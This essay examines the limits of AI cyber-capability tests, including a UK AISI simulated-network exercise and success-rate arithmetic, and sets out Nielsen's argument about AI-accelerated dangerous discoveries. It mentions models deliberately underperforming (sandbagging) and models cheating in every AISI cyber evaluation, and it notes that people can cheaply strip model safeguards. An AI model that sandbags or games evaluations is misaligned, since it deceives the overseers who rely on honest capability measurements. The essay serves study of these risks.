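The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. They also provide no evidence that a model could evade a good security team. But he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

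GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence of what it can do under these conditions. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of matching that result. AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Failures are much harder to interpret. By the same arithmetic, a model that fails twelve times in a row might still succeed 22% of the time. It might also do better with other tools, human advice or more computing power. AISI has found that AI agents succeed more often at cyber tasks when they can use more computing power. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it.

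A failure is an even worse guide to what the next model will do. Suppose an attack requires ten steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about nine times out of ten. Steady improvement at the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding.

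*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a more gradual improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of separate challenges. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, called "Elite". Those failures don't establish an upper bound, because GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have seemed just as convincing.

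Tests can also become too easy to measure the limits of a model's ability. AISI used to estimate how quickly AI was improving from the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two newer models then beat that trend. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests could no longer show how much more they could do.

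Even a success on a test doesn't always establish the lower bound on a model's ability that it seems to, because a model that finds a shortcut may not have the skill the test was supposed to measure. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

Tests can, in principle, set an upper bound on what a system can do. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a particular system can't carry out cyberattacks. Such an argument is most convincing if the system fails at something much easier than a real attack, even with plenty of help and no reason to hide its abilities. But that failure doesn't limit what the system could do after much more training, and certainly not what other systems can do.

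### Dangerous discoveries without a rogue AI

Nielsen's main concern is that superintelligence will lead to discoveries that can be used for harm, even if no AI turns against people. He expects it to speed up science, and he thinks a deep understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. For example, quantum mechanics led to computer chips and modern materials, but also to nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how to make a medical treatment safer will often have learned how to make something else more harmful.

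The worst possibility is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists. Nick Bostrom called this the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in 2019, but Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not human extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten extinction, but only by spending a large share of the world's resources. He argues that in 2026 bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups.

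Making AI obey its users would not solve this problem because some users would ask for dangerous things and people can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply. Nielsen compares this approach to trying to prevent fires by making safe matches. He regards a rogue superintelligence as a special case of the broader danger that people will discover something very destructive and hard to defend against.

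Nielsen therefore doesn't need Karnofsky's assumption that AIs will unite against humanity, but he has to assume more about undiscovered technology. He thinks superintelligence would very likely find recipes for ruin, though he acknowledges that people with different backgrounds have very different intuitions about this. His evidence is that humans have already stumbled on several terrible possibilities, including the lithium reaction in the Castle Bravo bomb, while exploring nature fairly slowly. That makes further unpleasant surprises likely, but no discovery so far has been both cheap and capable of killing everyone.

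### Unknown benefits and unknown defences

If nobody knows the limits of what AI could discover, nobody knows how much good it could do either. A critic in Persuasion suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the argument for doom, and finds the result much more plausible. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or even one vaccine against all such viruses. It might also help prevent asteroid strikes and famines, so blocking its development could leave people less safe.

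This is a good objection to counting only the unknown dangers, but it doesn't show that the dangers and benefits cancel out. People can often still get a useful invention after a delay, though some may die waiting, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. Nielsen also argues that the ability to defend against new threats doesn't automatically grow as fast as the ability to discover them, because defence often requires a whole society to change.

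A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a dangerous technology and the defence against it are equally easy to discover, and each has an average waiting time of 1/r years. Someone uses the weapon as soon as they discover it, but the defence takes D years to put in place. The chance that the weapon comes first is

1 − ½e^(−rD)

If each discovery takes ten years on average and the defence takes five years to deploy, r is 0.1, D is 5 and the chance is about 70%. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but deployment still takes five years, the chance rises to more than 99%. If AI also makes deployment ten times faster, the chance stays at about 70%.

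The model uses made-up numbers and assumes that both the weapon and the defence exist. It also leaves out defences that people could install before they knew what the threat was. Nielsen mentions one, making ordinary buildings much better at keeping germs out. Laboratories built to contain dangerous microbes cost only a few times as much per square foot as San Francisco property, so protecting buildings on a large scale might be affordable if the danger became serious enough.

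Computer security already has many defences of this kind. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch constantly for intruders, keep tested backups and disconnect old systems they can't protect. These measures would help against many attacks nobody has thought of yet. He acknowledged that the advice was old and only the urgency of following it was new.
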